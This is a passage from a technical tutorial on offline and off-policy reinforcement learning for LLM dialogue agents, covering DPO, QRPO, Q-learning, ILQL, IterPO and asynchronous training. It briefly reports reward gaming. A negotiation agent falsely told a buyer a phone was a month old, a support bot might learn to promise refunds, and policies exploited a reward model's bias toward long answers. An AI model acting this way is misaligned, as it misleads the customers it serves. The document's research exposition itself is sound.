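DPO uses only the order of the two responses' scores, so scores of 4 and 3.9 produce the same training pair as scores of 4 and 1. This helps if the reward model's order is more reliable than the size of its scores, but it treats near-ties as clear preferences. The loss can also fall while the better response becomes less likely. Suppose the better response's probability drops from 0.2 to 0.1 while the worse response's drops from 0.5 to 0.05. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62, and 85% of the probability is now on responses outside the pair.

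#### Regression on reward quantiles

If the company knew $Z$, it could train on single responses. But estimating $Z$ is infeasible in practice, because a few very high rewards dominate the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that for normally distributed rewards and $\beta = 0.1$, a reasonable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples.

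Their method, QRPO, replaces the reward with its quantile $q$, the share of the reference model's responses to the same history that score no higher. If the reference model's scores are continuous, their quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scale, and $Z$ is exactly $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$. Training then minimises a squared error:

$$\left(q - \beta\log Z - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid h)}\right)^2$$

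With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that beats 90% of the reference model's responses should become 3.7 times as likely, and an average one should become about one-fifteenth as likely. Each response has a definite target, so training doesn't keep lowering the probability of a bad response forever.

Before training, the developer has to generate reference responses to each history and score them. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 per history. When the training responses came from the reference model, more reference responses gave steadily better results. When the training responses came from a stronger model, one to three reference responses were enough, because most of the stronger model's responses scored higher than nearly all of the reference model's.

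Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO and two other methods on single-turn chat, training 225 models with each method. A frozen reward model, ArmoRM, scored the responses and ranked the pairs. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare responses.

| Model and training data | Before training | DPO | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 18.1% | 47.7% | 50.6% |
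| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 18.1% | 39.4% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 27.6% | 42.1% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 27.2% | 38.8% | 38.8% |

QRPO did at least as well as DPO in every row, but only one difference is large. ArmoRM's developers trained it not to favour long answers, and Matrenok and colleagues found less length bias in policies trained directly on its scores than in those trained on pairs. They suggest that turning scores into pairs loses this protection. However, QRPO's win rate in the second row is 65.6% without the length correction, so its answers may still have benefited from being long.

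### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends largely on what the company has recorded and what it can still generate. All of these methods need the recorded responses, their histories and the frozen reward model's scores.

| Method | What else it needs | What it assumes | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped importance weights | Token probabilities under $\mu$ | The old policy sometimes gave the responses the new one prefers | The logs are recent and come from a known model |
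| TOPR | Token probabilities under $\mu$, and a dividing line between good and bad | Responses below the line are really bad | The logs contain many clear failures |
| Reward-weighted fine-tuning | Non-negative rewards with a sensible zero | Good responses are already fairly common | The logs contain only text, or people wrote the responses |
| DRIFT | Several conversations per opening from the reference model | The response it trains on earned the return | Tasks are short and success is easy to check |
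| DPO on ranked pairs | Two responses per history and their reference probabilities | The reward model's order is right | The order is more reliable than the size of the scores |
| QRPO | One response per history, its reference probability and a few scored reference responses | Scores for one history are comparable and nearly continuous | The scores are reliable, but most histories have only one response |

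The company's archive contains responses from both retired chatbots and human staff, so the company could start with reward-weighted fine-tuning, which is the easiest method to try. It could try QRPO next, since QRPO needs only one archived response per history and the company can generate the reference responses without involving customers. Importance weights would be useful mainly for chats with the latest chatbot, if the company saved that model and its sampling settings.

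## Updating the policy with estimates of long-term value

A support agent that always gives the highest-scoring response can still handle a conversation badly. Suppose a customer's internet connection is down, and the frozen reward model scores a confident recommendation to restart 0.6 and a question about the red light 0.4. The company adds a reward of 1 if the connection works by the next turn, which happens 30% of the time after the recommendation and 80% of the time after the question. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the recommendation has a value of $0.6 + 0.9\times0.3 = 0.87$ and the question has a value of $0.4 + 0.9\times0.8 = 1.12$.

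A Q-function estimates these totals. For a policy $\pi$, $Q^\pi(h,y)$ is the expected return if the agent responds to history $h$ with $y$ and follows $\pi$ afterward. The value of the history, $V^\pi(h)$, is the average of $Q^\pi(h,y)$ over responses $y$ sampled from $\pi$.

### The Bellman update and Q-learning

A return is the current reward plus the discounted return from the next turn. If $h'$ is the history after the customer's reply, then

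$$Q^\pi(h,y) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\,Q^\pi(h',y')\big], \qquad y' \sim \pi(\cdot\mid h')$$

This is the Bellman equation. For an agent that always continues with the best response, the next response is the one with the highest value:

$$Q^*(h,y) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\max_{y'}Q^*(h',y')\big]$$

Q-learning turns the second equation into a training method. For each recorded turn, it computes the target $r + \gamma\max_{y'}Q(h',y')$ from its current estimates and moves $Q(h,y)$ towards it. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping. Developers usually compute the target with a second copy of the network that changes slowly, because otherwise every update would also move the target.

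Q-learning suits an archive because it doesn't need the old chatbot's probabilities. The target depends on what followed a response, however rarely the chatbot gave it. Q-learning can also combine parts of different chats. Suppose the old chatbot sometimes asked about the red light but always ignored the answer, so those chats received no reward. In other chats, customers mentioned the red light themselves and staff fixed the fault. If the Q-function treats the two situations as similar, it gives the history after the question a value near 1 and the question itself a value near 0.9, although no recorded chat contains both the question and the fix.

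### How the maximum selects mistakes

Training corrects the Q-function only on recorded responses, but the maximum is taken over every response the agent could give. Suppose the agent chooses among 20,000 tokens that each have a true value of 0.5, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest estimate will average about 1.3, even if the largest possible return is 1.

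*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls such errors extrapolation error. An agent that learns online eventually tries an overrated response, gets a poor result and lowers its estimate, but one that learns from a fixed dataset can't try the response and so gets no result to correct its estimate.

Bootstrapping then passes the error to earlier turns. If the maximum covers only five candidates with the same errors, it is too high by about 0.23 on average, which makes the target one turn earlier too high by 0.21. Each earlier turn adds its own error, so after ten turns the estimate is too high by about 1.4. When each action is a token, a single response can contain dozens of these steps.

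*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found the effect in Atari games. Each algorithm learned from a single policy's recorded play, and the existing ones did worse than that policy. A version of batch-constrained Q-learning, the method introduced in the 2018 paper, did best. This algorithm uses a model of the recorded behaviour to identify likely actions, then selects the one with the highest Q-value.

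### Way Off-Policy learning

Dialogue makes the problem harder because it has many more possible actions than a game. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) proposed two remedies, which Jaques and colleagues developed in the 2020 paper on human-centric dialogue training. After removing profanities, invalid inputs and one-character responses, they had 45,179 pairs of user input and agent response to train an agent with a 20,000-token vocabulary.

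The target for each token in a response, except the last, uses the estimated values of the next token. For the last token, the program adds the user's recorded reply to the history and uses the estimated values for the first token of the agent's next response.

The first remedy makes the estimates pessimistic. Dropout switches off random parts of a neural network, so running the same input several times gives several estimates. Jaques and colleagues ran the target network five times and kept the lowest value. If a response is well represented in the data and its estimates range from 0.5 to 0.6, its target is 0.5. An unfamiliar response with estimates from 0.1 to 0.9 gets a target of 0.1, although its average estimate may be just as high.

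The second remedy is a KL penalty towards a pretrained language model $p$. At each token $a$, the agent earns

$$\frac{r}{c} + \log p(a\mid h) - \log\pi(a\mid h)$$

Jaques and colleagues set $c = 2$. A token that the language model gives a probability of one in a million then needs about 23 more points of reward than a token with a probability of 0.1 to make up the difference in $\log p$. The last term rewards variety because it is larger when the agent spreads its probability over several tokens.

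One version, called Ψ-learning, also replaces the maximum in the target with a softer quantity:

$$\log\sum_{a} p(a\mid h')\exp Q(h',a)$$

Suppose one of two possible tokens has a probability of 99.9% under the language model and a value of 0.5, and the other has a probability of 0.1% and a mistaken value of 1.5. The maximum value is 1.5, but this formula gives 0.502, so the mistake barely affects the target.

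Jaques and colleagues used fixed formulas to compute eight rewards from users' reactions and features of the text, rather than training a reward model on ratings. They measured sentiment with a model that predicts emojis, measured laughter by searching for strings such as "ha" and "lol", and rewarded responses that contained a question word or a question mark. They had started with 30 candidate rewards and kept those that were higher for responses users had upvoted. Only a fifth of the total weight went to users' reactions. The rest went to the agent's own wording and its similarity to the user's message, both of which the agent can change without pleasing users.

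For the test, 80 people talked with the agents for at least six turns each and rated them on five seven-point scales, so the total can range from 5 to 35. The supervised baseline is the pretrained model before any reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Fluency | Diversity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning on the records | 2.85 | 1.15 | 8.70 |
| Q-learning with dropout | 2.15 | 1.60 | 9.38 |
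| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 1.49 | 3.22 | 10.17 |
| KL penalty with Ψ-learning | 2.73 | 2.30 | 11.30 |
| KL penalty with Q-learning | 2.88 | 2.65 | 12.18 |
| Supervised baseline | 3.83 | 4.05 | 16.03 |

The KL penalty clearly helped, while the effect of dropout was within the margin of error. The plain Q-learning agent did little but ask questions, in sentences of the maximum length. The batch-constrained agent chose among tokens from the language model, but its Q-function had drifted so far from that model that its choices were close to random.

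Even the best trained agent was rated 3.85 points below the baseline model it started from. Jaques and colleagues suggest that the dataset was too small, so the agents kept returning to a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards, and repeated themselves. The ratings partly support this. Diversity fell the most, but it accounts for only 1.4 of the 3.85 points, and fluency and empathy fell too. An agent trained only to avoid repetition scored 15.48, which is within the margin of error of the baseline.

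The rewards may also have been inadequate. Users laughed more and expressed more positive sentiment with the KL-penalised agents than with the baseline, so training improved what it rewarded, but they still preferred talking to the baseline. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards were not enough to raise overall quality. A second experiment with a stronger baseline had the same outcome: the baseline scored 18.59 and the best trained agent scored 14.67.

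The discount factor was 0.5. Each token was a step, so a reward ten tokens later counted for only about a thousandth of its value. The experiment therefore tested ways to control overestimation more than it tested planning across turns.

### Staying with plausible or recorded responses

Two methods from 2022 avoid taking a maximum over responses that nobody has seen. Verma and colleagues trained CHAI to sell items on Craigslist, a site for classified advertisements. A GPT-2 language model, fine-tuned on human negotiations, wrote five candidate responses for each recorded turn. The target took the maximum over these candidates, combined with sampled prices:

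$$r + \gamma\max_{i} Q(h',y_i), \qquad y_1,\dots,y_5 \sim \text{language model}$$

Taking the maximum over five plausible responses still overestimates long-term value, but much less than taking it over 20,000 tokens. When the agent is in use, the language model again writes five candidates, and the agent samples one, favouring those with high Q-values.

The best version of CHAI closed 89% of its negotiations with five simulated buyers, and its revenue averaged 0.67 of the listing price, counting failed sales as zero. The same language model without a Q-function closed 33% and averaged 0.21. Adding two other safeguards against overestimates made little difference, so most of the gain seems to come from using the Q-function to score the language model's candidate responses. In a study with 16 people, CHAI scored 15.8 out of 20 for conversation quality, while the plain language model scored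 12.8.

Verma and colleagues warn that nothing in the reward encourages truthfulness. In one sample conversation, the agent told a buyer that a phone was a month old, although the advertisement gave no age. A support chatbot trained only on solved cases and satisfied customers could similarly learn to promise refunds.

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, removed the explicit maximum. Their method, ILQL, learns a value $V(h)$ alongside $Q(h,y)$ and evaluates only recorded tokens. With $u = Q(h,y) - V(h)$, it minimises

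$$\big|\kappa - \mathbf{1}[u<0]\big|\,u^2$$

where $\mathbf{1}[u<0]$ is 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. With $\kappa = 0.5$, $V$ becomes the ordinary average of the recorded Q-values. A higher $\kappa$ gives more weight to values above $V$. If a tenth of the recorded choices are worth 1 and the rest nothing, $V$ is 0.1 for $\kappa = 0.5$, 0.5 for $\kappa = 0.9$ and 0.92 for $\kappa = 0.99$. It approaches the best recorded choice without consulting any unrecorded one. The target for $Q$ is then $r + \gamma V(h')$.

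ILQL fine-tunes one model to imitate the records. It then raises the model's probability of tokens for which $Q$ exceeds $V$ and lowers it for the others, without training a new policy. An extra loss lowers the Q-values of tokens missing from the records, because the imitating model occasionally generates one.

Snell and colleagues tested ILQL in a game where an agent asks questions about a hidden image. The agent lost a point for every turn in which a separate model couldn't identify the image from the conversation. In a harder version, it also lost two points whenever the other player answered "yes" or "no". ILQL scored −5.6 in this version, compared with −10.1 for an adaptation of Ψ-learning and −10.9 for an agent that imitated the recorded conversations.

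A single-step method provides the most useful comparison. It estimates how well each response worked under the recorded behaviour and then favours the best ones. Without repeated bootstrapping, it scored −5.9, more than 90% of the way from imitation's score to ILQL's. ILQL's advantage grew to about one point when the penalty also covered other uninformative answers. With the original reward, for which the human questions were already close to ideal, all the methods scored about the same.

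### Using a language model's own outputs as values

ILQL needs three networks during training and took about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning, even with a small GPT-2 model. *Q-SFT* (2024) says value-based methods are hard to scale to models with billions of parameters, and proposes a training objective close to ordinary fine-tuning so that the pretrained weights remain useful. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, suggests that most current training is still on-policy because the number of possible actions is huge, rewards are rare and sequences are long.

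A newer approach uses a language model's logits, the scores that determine the probability of each possible next token. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats these logits as Q-values, so the same network serves as policy and Q-function.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Value-Based Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, corrected a flaw in that method. The older loss changes the policy even when every reward is zero. Their version, ReVal, minimises

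$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid h)} + V_\theta(h) - V_{\text{ref}}(h) - \frac{r(h,y)}{\beta}\right)^2$$

where $V$ is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the first token's logits. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so with no reward the loss is zero and nothing changes. When the loss is zero for every response, $V_\theta - V_{\text{ref}}$ equals $\log Z(h)$, the constant that QRPO has to calculate from reward quantiles. ReVal learns this constant as part of the policy. The loss comes from adding up the Bellman errors of all the tokens in a response, where the values between tokens cancel. As with QRPO, this works only for single responses, because customers' replies aren't predictable.

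ReVal stores generated responses for five rounds and uses each about twice. Wang and colleagues trained it on mathematics problems and compared it with GRPO, a common on-policy method that generates several responses to a prompt and favours those scoring above the group's average. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 45.6% accuracy on seven tests with ReVal and 43.4% with GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 39.6% with ReVal and 38.4% with GRPO. When the model trained on a single problem, ReVal reached high scores in about a quarter as many steps. In a more realistic test with one response per problem, it reduced total training time by 18%.

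ReVal needs careful adjustment. With rewards of 1 and 0, a wrong answer only pulls the policy back towards the reference model, so when training the larger model, Wang and colleagues subtracted the group's average from each reward. They also replaced that model's reference model with the current policy every 200 steps, because learning otherwise stalled. A fixed rule checked the answers, and the stored responses were never more than a few rounds old, so the results don't show how ReVal would perform with a learned reward model or an archive of old chats.

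### IterPO: a Q-function as the frozen reward model

The broadband company can use a Q-function without taking a maximum in the target or training a new kind of language model. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, developed such a method at Meta, called IterPO. It repeats four steps:

1. Deploy the current agent and record complete conversations.
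2. Compute the discounted return from every turn, and train a model $\hat Q(h,y)$ to predict it from the history and response.
3. Freeze $\hat Q$ and use it as the reward model for ordinary single-turn training. The agent writes several new responses to each recorded history, $\hat Q$ scores them, and GRPO favours the better ones.
4. Deploy the new agent and start again with its conversations.

The second step is ordinary regression on observed returns, so errors in one estimate don't carry over into another. In the third step, $\hat Q$ predicts how the conversation would end, so the step doesn't need a simulated user to continue it. REFUEL, by contrast, compares two responses by playing out the conversation after each one.

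The company could count a solved case as the reward. It could instead add up the frozen reward model's scores for each turn, provided a score of zero means the same thing across conversation histories.

#### Why single-turn training can improve a whole conversation

Suppose the new policy $\pi'$ is at least as good as the old policy $\pi$ by the old policy's Q-function, at every history:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'}\big[Q^\pi(h,y)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[Q^\pi(h,y)\big]$$

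Then $\pi'$ is at least as good over the whole conversation. To see why, let the new agent give only the first response and the old one continue. By the condition, the expected return can't fall. Now let the new agent give the second response too. The same condition applies to the history it has reached, so the return again can't fall. Continuing to the end replaces the old agent completely. Adding up the gains gives

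$$V^{\pi'}(h_0) - V^{\pi}(h_0) = \sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{h_t\sim\pi'}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'}Q^\pi(h_t,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}Q^\pi(h_t,y)\Big]$$

This sum is over histories that the new agent reaches, but IterPO trains on histories that the old agent reached, so the improvement may not carry over to the new ones. Repeated deployment helps because each round supplies histories from a more recent agent.

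The argument also assumes a correct Q-function. Jiang and colleagues prove a version for an estimate that is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ for any history and response. If training finds the best policy according to that estimate, without a KL penalty, the result is

$$V^{\pi'}(h_0) \ge V^\pi(h_0) - \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the new agent could be worse by a full point. Without a KL penalty, this bound can limit the damage but can't guarantee an improvement. The value of $\varepsilon$ is also hard to know, because it covers responses that nobody has tried, and training will favour any that $\hat Q$ overrates.

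#### What the Q-function describes

$\hat Q$ predicts what happens if the deployed agent takes over after the response. If that agent asks about the red light but ignores the answer, its question will have a low value, and one round of training won't reveal that the question could be useful. The first round may instead teach the agent what to do when a customer has said the light is red. Once the new agent is deployed, its questions lead to solutions, and the next Q-function can give them a higher value. Improvements can therefore spread backwards through a conversation over several deployments. However, the first round may make the question so rare that the second has no examples of it.

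Jiang and colleagues don't estimate the best possible policy's Q-function directly because that would bring back the maximum over responses, and each repetition would push the policy further from the recorded data.

The data still needs to cover a range of responses, so if the deployed agent almost always gives the same response, Jiang and colleagues suggest prompting it to vary its tone, length and other characteristics at random. But returns from those conversations reflect the more varied agent's behavior, so estimating values for the original agent requires importance weights or Bellman updates.

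#### Results in six negotiations

Jiang and colleagues tested IterPO on six negotiation tasks, such as selling an item, dividing money and agreeing on a job offer. The agent and its partner were both 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, and they trained only the agent. Each of the four training rounds used 400 new conversations. For the Q-function, they put a small network on top of a frozen copy of the agent's language model and trained that network from scratch every round. They did not use a KL penalty.

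The table shows the average discounted return in 100 new scenarios per task. "Current turn only" is the same procedure with $\gamma = 0$, so the scoring model ignores later turns. KTO learned from labels that marked whether a conversation ended in agreement. ArCHer learned Q-values by bootstrapping, with an upper average like ILQL's.

| Task | Before training | Current turn only | KTO | ArCHer | IterPO |
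|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist sale | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Dividing money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Project agreement | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

IterPO had the highest return in five tasks, but its lead was clear only in the books, hats and balls task and the project agreement task. In the Craigslist sale, predicting later turns added almost nothing. The results are averages of three training runs, and for the job offer the spread between runs was nearly as large as IterPO's lead over training on the current turn.

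The exception was dividing camping supplies, the task with the lowest agreement rate at the start. A third of the negotiations failed, so they earned nothing and gave little information about which deals were better. Learning directly from agreement may have suited this task. Jiang and colleagues note that IterPO can learn only if the initial agent succeeds often enough.

Part of the gain came from speed, since discounting favours early deals and most conversations became shorter during training. The deals themselves also improved in all six tasks. In two tasks, the agents revealed less about their own priorities, made more use of what their partner told them, and traded items they valued little for ones they valued more.

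The partner was a fixed language model, so some of these gains may come from exploiting patterns in its replies. The experiment doesn't show whether customers, who vary more and can leave at any time, would respond the same way.

For the broadband company, the choice of conversations matters even more with IterPO than with reward-weighted fine-tuning. If the company trained $\hat Q$ on the whole archive, the predicted returns would partly reflect what happened when human staff continued the chat with tools the agent lacks. The new agent could then learn to start procedures it can't finish. The company should train $\hat Q$ on complete chats with its latest chatbot, and collect new chats after each release.

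## What reusing data saves and what stale data costs

Researchers often call off-policy training sample-efficient, but a "sample" can be a customer's rating, a conversation with a customer or a model's response. The broadband company budgets separately for each of these and for time.

| Budget | What uses it up | What saves it |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | People rating or comparing responses | A frozen reward model, which scores new responses without new ratings |
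| Live conversations | Customers talking to an unfinished agent | Learning from recorded chats |
| Generated text | The agent writing responses for training | Using each response in several updates |
| Elapsed time | Generation and training waiting for each other | Running the two in parallel |

Suppose a training run has 1,000 updates of 128 responses each. The run needs 128,000 scores, more than three times the number of chats that customers rated. The frozen reward model produces all of them, and the company can reuse each stored score. If each response is used in four updates, the agent generates 32,000 responses instead of 128,000. Running generation and training in parallel shortens the run but doesn't change either number.

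Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, measured the saving in generated text. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write code using OAPL. Like QRPO, OAPL gives every response a definite target, but its reference model is the copy that generated the responses. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem and trained on them for about 400 updates. The updated model then wrote new solutions to 4,000 of the problems and trained on those for four passes. The two rounds used about 200,000 solutions. DeepCoder, which started from the same model and trained with a variant of GRPO, used about 650,000. Adjusting for shorter solutions early in DeepCoder's training reduces that figure to 580,000. On 279 test problems, the OAPL model did as well as DeepCoder or slightly better.

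### Overlapping generation and training

Suppose a batch of responses takes 60 seconds to generate and 40 seconds to train on. Running the two steps one after the other takes 100 seconds. In asynchronous training, the steps run on separate machines, so the agent can train on one batch while a copy of it generates the next, and each round takes about 60 seconds. However, the agent always learns from responses generated by a slightly older version of itself.

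A company with only one set of machines has less to gain from running generation and training in parallel. It can still save time, because in sequential training many machines sit idle until the longest response in the batch is complete. If generation and training already kept every machine busy, dividing the machines between them would slow both and save nothing. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, gave every method the same six graphics processors and found that a training step took 97 seconds in sequence and 26 seconds in parallel.

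Parallel training made each step faster, but the model learned less per step. Over 300 steps, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached an average accuracy of 41.1% on six mathematics tests with sequential training, compared with 36.3% with parallel training. Li and colleagues traced the staleness to two sources. A response becomes stale while the model is still generating it, because updates continue, and becomes more stale while it waits in a queue. Once the learner has enough responses to stay busy, the added staleness from queueing brings no benefit.

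The PACE method therefore discards some of the surplus. If 150 responses are waiting and the target is 100, it aims to reject a third. When it chooses which to reject, time in the queue counts in full, but time spent writing counts less if the updated model still gives the text similar probabilities. Rejecting purely by age would penalize long responses, which take longer to write and often belong to harder problems. With PACE, accuracy reached 41.3% at 28 seconds per step. PACE saves time but wastes some generated text, which is worthwhile if the company's machines can write more responses than the learner can use.

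### How often to refresh the generating copy

Lanchantin and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the company's situation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO for 1,500 updates and varied how often the copy that generated answers received the learner's latest parameters. The prompts were 1,000 opening messages from real users in WildChat. A fixed, learned reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the answers to each message, and the best and worst formed a training pair.

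The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the answers.

| Training | Refresh | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO | Never (offline) | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO | Every 10 updates | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
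| DPO | Every 5 updates | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO | Every update (online) | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every update (online) | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

In the first column of scores, offline DPO achieved just under half of online DPO's improvement, and refreshing every ten updates achieved 97% of it. Refreshing every five updates did slightly worse than every ten on AlpacaEval, so the small differences probably reflect variation between runs. In the last column, however, refreshing every ten updates scored seven points below online training, with a margin of error of about two points on each score.

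The offline version was also at a disadvantage because it reused a small set of messages, which the company could avoid. Its 1,500 updates used 32 prompts each, so it went through the same 1,000 messages 48 times, always with answers from the starting model. Two million varied chats might make offline training more competitive.

The experiment used only opening messages, so it does not capture how histories drift in longer conversations. Lanchantin and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint of each run with the same reward model used to train it, which can favour a checkpoint that exploits the reward model's mistakes. They adjusted for length when choosing, because the policy had learned to exploit the reward model's preference for long answers. The final judges were different models, which makes the ranking more credible, but no people rated the answers. Training online on chat alone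 lowered accuracy on a mathematics test from 47% to 35%. Adding mathematics problems to the training raised accuracy to 57% and slightly improved the chat scores.

With a refresh every 100 updates, training on chat was too unstable to use. The same interval worked in mathematics, where a program checked the answers. Accuracy there was 58.9%, compared with 58.7% online and 53.7% offline. We can't tell from these runs whether the learned reward caused the difference, because the chat runs also had a KL penalty one tenth as strong, a reference model that never changed, and a much smaller value of a setting called Adam epsilon. Lanchantin and colleagues found that larger values of epsilon prevented many sudden failures.

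In *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024), Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to follow instructions, generating new responses while the model learned from older ones. Training was 40% faster than when generation and learning ran in sequence, and final performance was the same.

Of the algorithms tested, online DPO was the most robust to old responses, probably because it compares two responses without using the probabilities assigned to them by the copy that generated them. Larger policies also tolerated more staleness, so if the company tests refresh intervals on a small model, it may choose one that is needlessly short for the full-size agent. Attempts to save still more computation reduced performance.

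### Training on much older responses

Importance weights can correct for data generated by an outdated copy of the model, but they become more uneven as the copy ages. In the failed runs that *Stable Asynchrony* describes, the effective sample size fell first. Then the KL divergence between the generating copy and the learner rose sharply, and accuracy collapsed.

The paper's method, VCPO, makes smaller updates when the weights are uneven. Let $\rho$ be the effective sample size divided by the number of responses in the batch, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. VCPO uses

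$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \eta\sqrt{\frac{\rho_{\text{stale}}}{\rho_{\text{fresh}}}}$$

where $\rho_{\text{fresh}}$ comes from an update on fresh responses. If $\rho$ is 0.9 for fresh responses and 0.225 for stale ones, the learning rate is halved. VCPO also changes the baseline that it subtracts from the rewards. Responses with large weights and large gradients count most in this baseline, because they cause most of the noise.

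With VCPO, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained stably on responses 128 updates old and matched on-policy training. But the time savings had stopped growing by a delay of ten updates, so tolerating a delay of 128 is useful as a safety margin but saves no more time. At a delay of ten, 400 updates on competition mathematics took 93 processor-hours instead of 134, and accuracy was 71.6% instead of 72.0%.

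The largest saving came in a task where the model could call tools several times before answering. Processor time fell from 420 hours to 169, with a delay of only two updates. The asynchronous run needed about a quarter fewer updates to reach the on-policy accuracy, and processor time per update fell by a factor of 1.8.

*COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) corrects a second error. An importance weight adjusts for how often the current model would choose a token, but the estimate of that token's value still reflects how the old copy finished the response. COPC therefore also applies clipped probability ratios to the later steps used to estimate that value.

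The two corrections affect each other, so developers need to tune them together. Hu and colleagues found that loosening the limits on the value correction improved accuracy when the limits on the token weights were strict, but reduced it when those limits were loose.

COPC's accuracy on a mathematics competition was similar for delays from 8 to 64 updates. In a second task, where a 3-billion-parameter model answered questions using a search engine, COPC averaged 44.6%, compared with 41.8% for the best earlier asynchronous method and 40.8% for COPC without the value correction. Most of the earlier methods collapsed late in training. Sequential PPO took about 1.7 times as long per step as COPC.

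### Predicting a collapse

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, examined ordinary GRPO without extra corrections for staleness. They trained two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on competition mathematics, varying the refresh interval and the learning rate. The table shows the number of updates before the reward collapsed. These numbers were the same for both models.

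| Refresh interval | Learning rate $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 updates | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 updates | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 updates | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapses depends on the product of the refresh interval $s$ and the learning rate $\eta$. Training, including in some longer runs, was stable when $s\eta$ was at most $2.56\times10^{-6}$ and collapsed when it was $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or more. This makes sense because $s\eta$ roughly measures how far the learner can move before the next refresh. If the company doubles the interval, it should therefore halve the learning rate, but then it may need twice as many updates to change the agent by the same amount.

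The time to collapse, by contrast, depends only on the learning rate:

$$t_{\text{collapse}} \approx \frac{3.2\times10^{-5}}{\eta}$$

A lower learning rate can therefore postpone a collapse without preventing it. With a refresh every 32 updates, a run at $10^{-7}$ lasted 320 updates before it failed, while one at $8\times10^{-8}$ was still stable after about 1,400. For the first few hundred updates, the company could not have told the two runs apart by their rising rewards.

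The numbers in the table are neat partly because Song and colleagues recorded collapse only at refreshes. A time of 32 updates with an interval of 32 therefore means that the first refreshed copy had already failed. Most of the settings also had only one run. The constants vary between set-ups, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lasted twice as long at each learning rate that led to a collapse.

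### When the set-up decides the result

Comparisons between methods for stale data can also go wrong because of the code around them. Pan (2026), in *Probe the Harness*, compared truncated importance weights and PPO clipping with a new method, SAN, which doesn't use the generating copy's probabilities. The task was school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. SAN finished ahead in two separate training systems, but when Pan read through the code and logs line by line, four faults came to light:

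- The PPO runs compared the learner's probabilities with the learner's own recomputed ones. The ratio was always 1, so clipping never happened. With a refresh every 96 updates, accuracy rose to 73–74% and then fell below 30%. Truncated weights that used the generating copy's recorded probabilities ended at 76–79%.
- A setting for the order of the data never reached the runs with truncated weights, so three runs that should have used different orders all used the same one.
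- In the smaller training system, the queue supplied the same first batch of 48 responses for 33 updates in a row. The reward with truncated weights later fell to zero. With a new batch for every update, it reached 0.70.
- Two variants of SAN used a different formula from the one in the paper's draft.

After the corrections, the two methods performed equally well in the main system, although SAN still led by 7 to 10 points in the smaller one. The third fault also shows that the harm from reusing a batch depends on the method, because the repetition hardly affected SAN. The harm to the other method appeared only after update 50, long after the queue had moved on to new batches.

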